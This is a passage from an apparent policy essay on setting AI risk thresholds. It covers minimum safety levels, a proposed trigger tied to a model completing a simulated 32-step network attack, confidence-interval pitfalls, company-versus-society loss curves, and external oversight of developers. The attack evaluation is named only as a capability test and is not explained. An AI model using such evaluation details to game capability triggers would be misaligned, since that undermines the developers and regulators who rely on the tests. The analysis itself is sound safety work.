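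### Limiting the damage

A company can set a minimum level of protection before it calculates any returns. If the board of the example company requires the chance of catastrophe to be no higher than 0.7% a year, the company has to buy B, even though A has a higher return. It can then rank other purchases by return. Unlike the British rule on gross disproportion, such a minimum doesn't depend on an estimate of the loss avoided.

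*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a rule for AI that doesn't depend on any of the paper's dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, given a fixed amount of computation. The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, but it doesn't, because a single success always puts the lower end of the proposed type of interval above zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and a 79% chance in thirty, so the proposal is right to fix the number of runs in advance.

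A minimum can also be too expensive. If B cost $100 million a year, it would cost more than the $82 million it saves society as a whole, and the money could prevent more harm elsewhere. Whoever sets the minimum should occasionally compare its cost with the losses it prevents across society.

Publishing separate curves for the company and for society would make that check possible. In the example, both curves include a 1% chance of catastrophe, but the company's ends at $502 million and society's at about $20.5 billion. A single combined curve would hide which losses the company has a financial reason to prevent. Chakravorti (2026) proposes a similar separation in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. He objects that the filing treats harm to the public as a possible cost to shareholders, and asks Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering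 matters such as who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

Break-even values help when the outside harm is very uncertain. B breaks even if it prevents 20% of catastrophes when only the company's losses are counted, or about 0.5% when everyone's are. Readers who doubt the $20 billion can judge whether a smaller figure would change the decision.

Outsiders can also set the inputs, preferably before anyone knows the result. To do so, they need access to the developer's test data and some power to demand it. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, no existing law provides this access and power for a minimum standard shared by all developers. California's law, for example, penalises a developer only for breaking its own published rules. Insurers have money at stake, which should make them careful, but Trout cites cases of insurers underpricing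 risks to win customers or encouraging box-ticking. Commey suggests documenting the evidence for each release decision and the events that would reopen it, such as a new foreign model or a sharp fall in the cost of running one.

### Do people do better without a model?

Defenders of the calculation reply that people who judge without one make the same omissions but don't show them. A committee that chooses safeguards by discussion can also forget outsiders, refused requests and unfamiliar events, and its members may include the person who wants the product released. If the committee uses a model, a critic can at least point out what the model omits and ask for a new calculation.

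The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 supports this argument. Nuclear regulators had previously relied mainly on physical barriers and on judgement about the worst accidents. The study found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor events rather than the large failures regulators had concentrated on. It met intense criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979, but the accident at Three Mile Island that year developed from minor events of that kind.

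The reply is convincing as long as people read the assumptions. A manager who sees only "A, 150%; B, 100%" in a budget table learns nothing about the $20 billion, and may trust the ranking more because it came from a simulation. People relying on judgement can also give weight to things they can't price, as the nuclear commission's staff did when they recommended filtered vents. A company can keep some of that advantage by printing the main omissions beside each return, so that B's entry would read "100%, excluding $80 million a year of harm to others".
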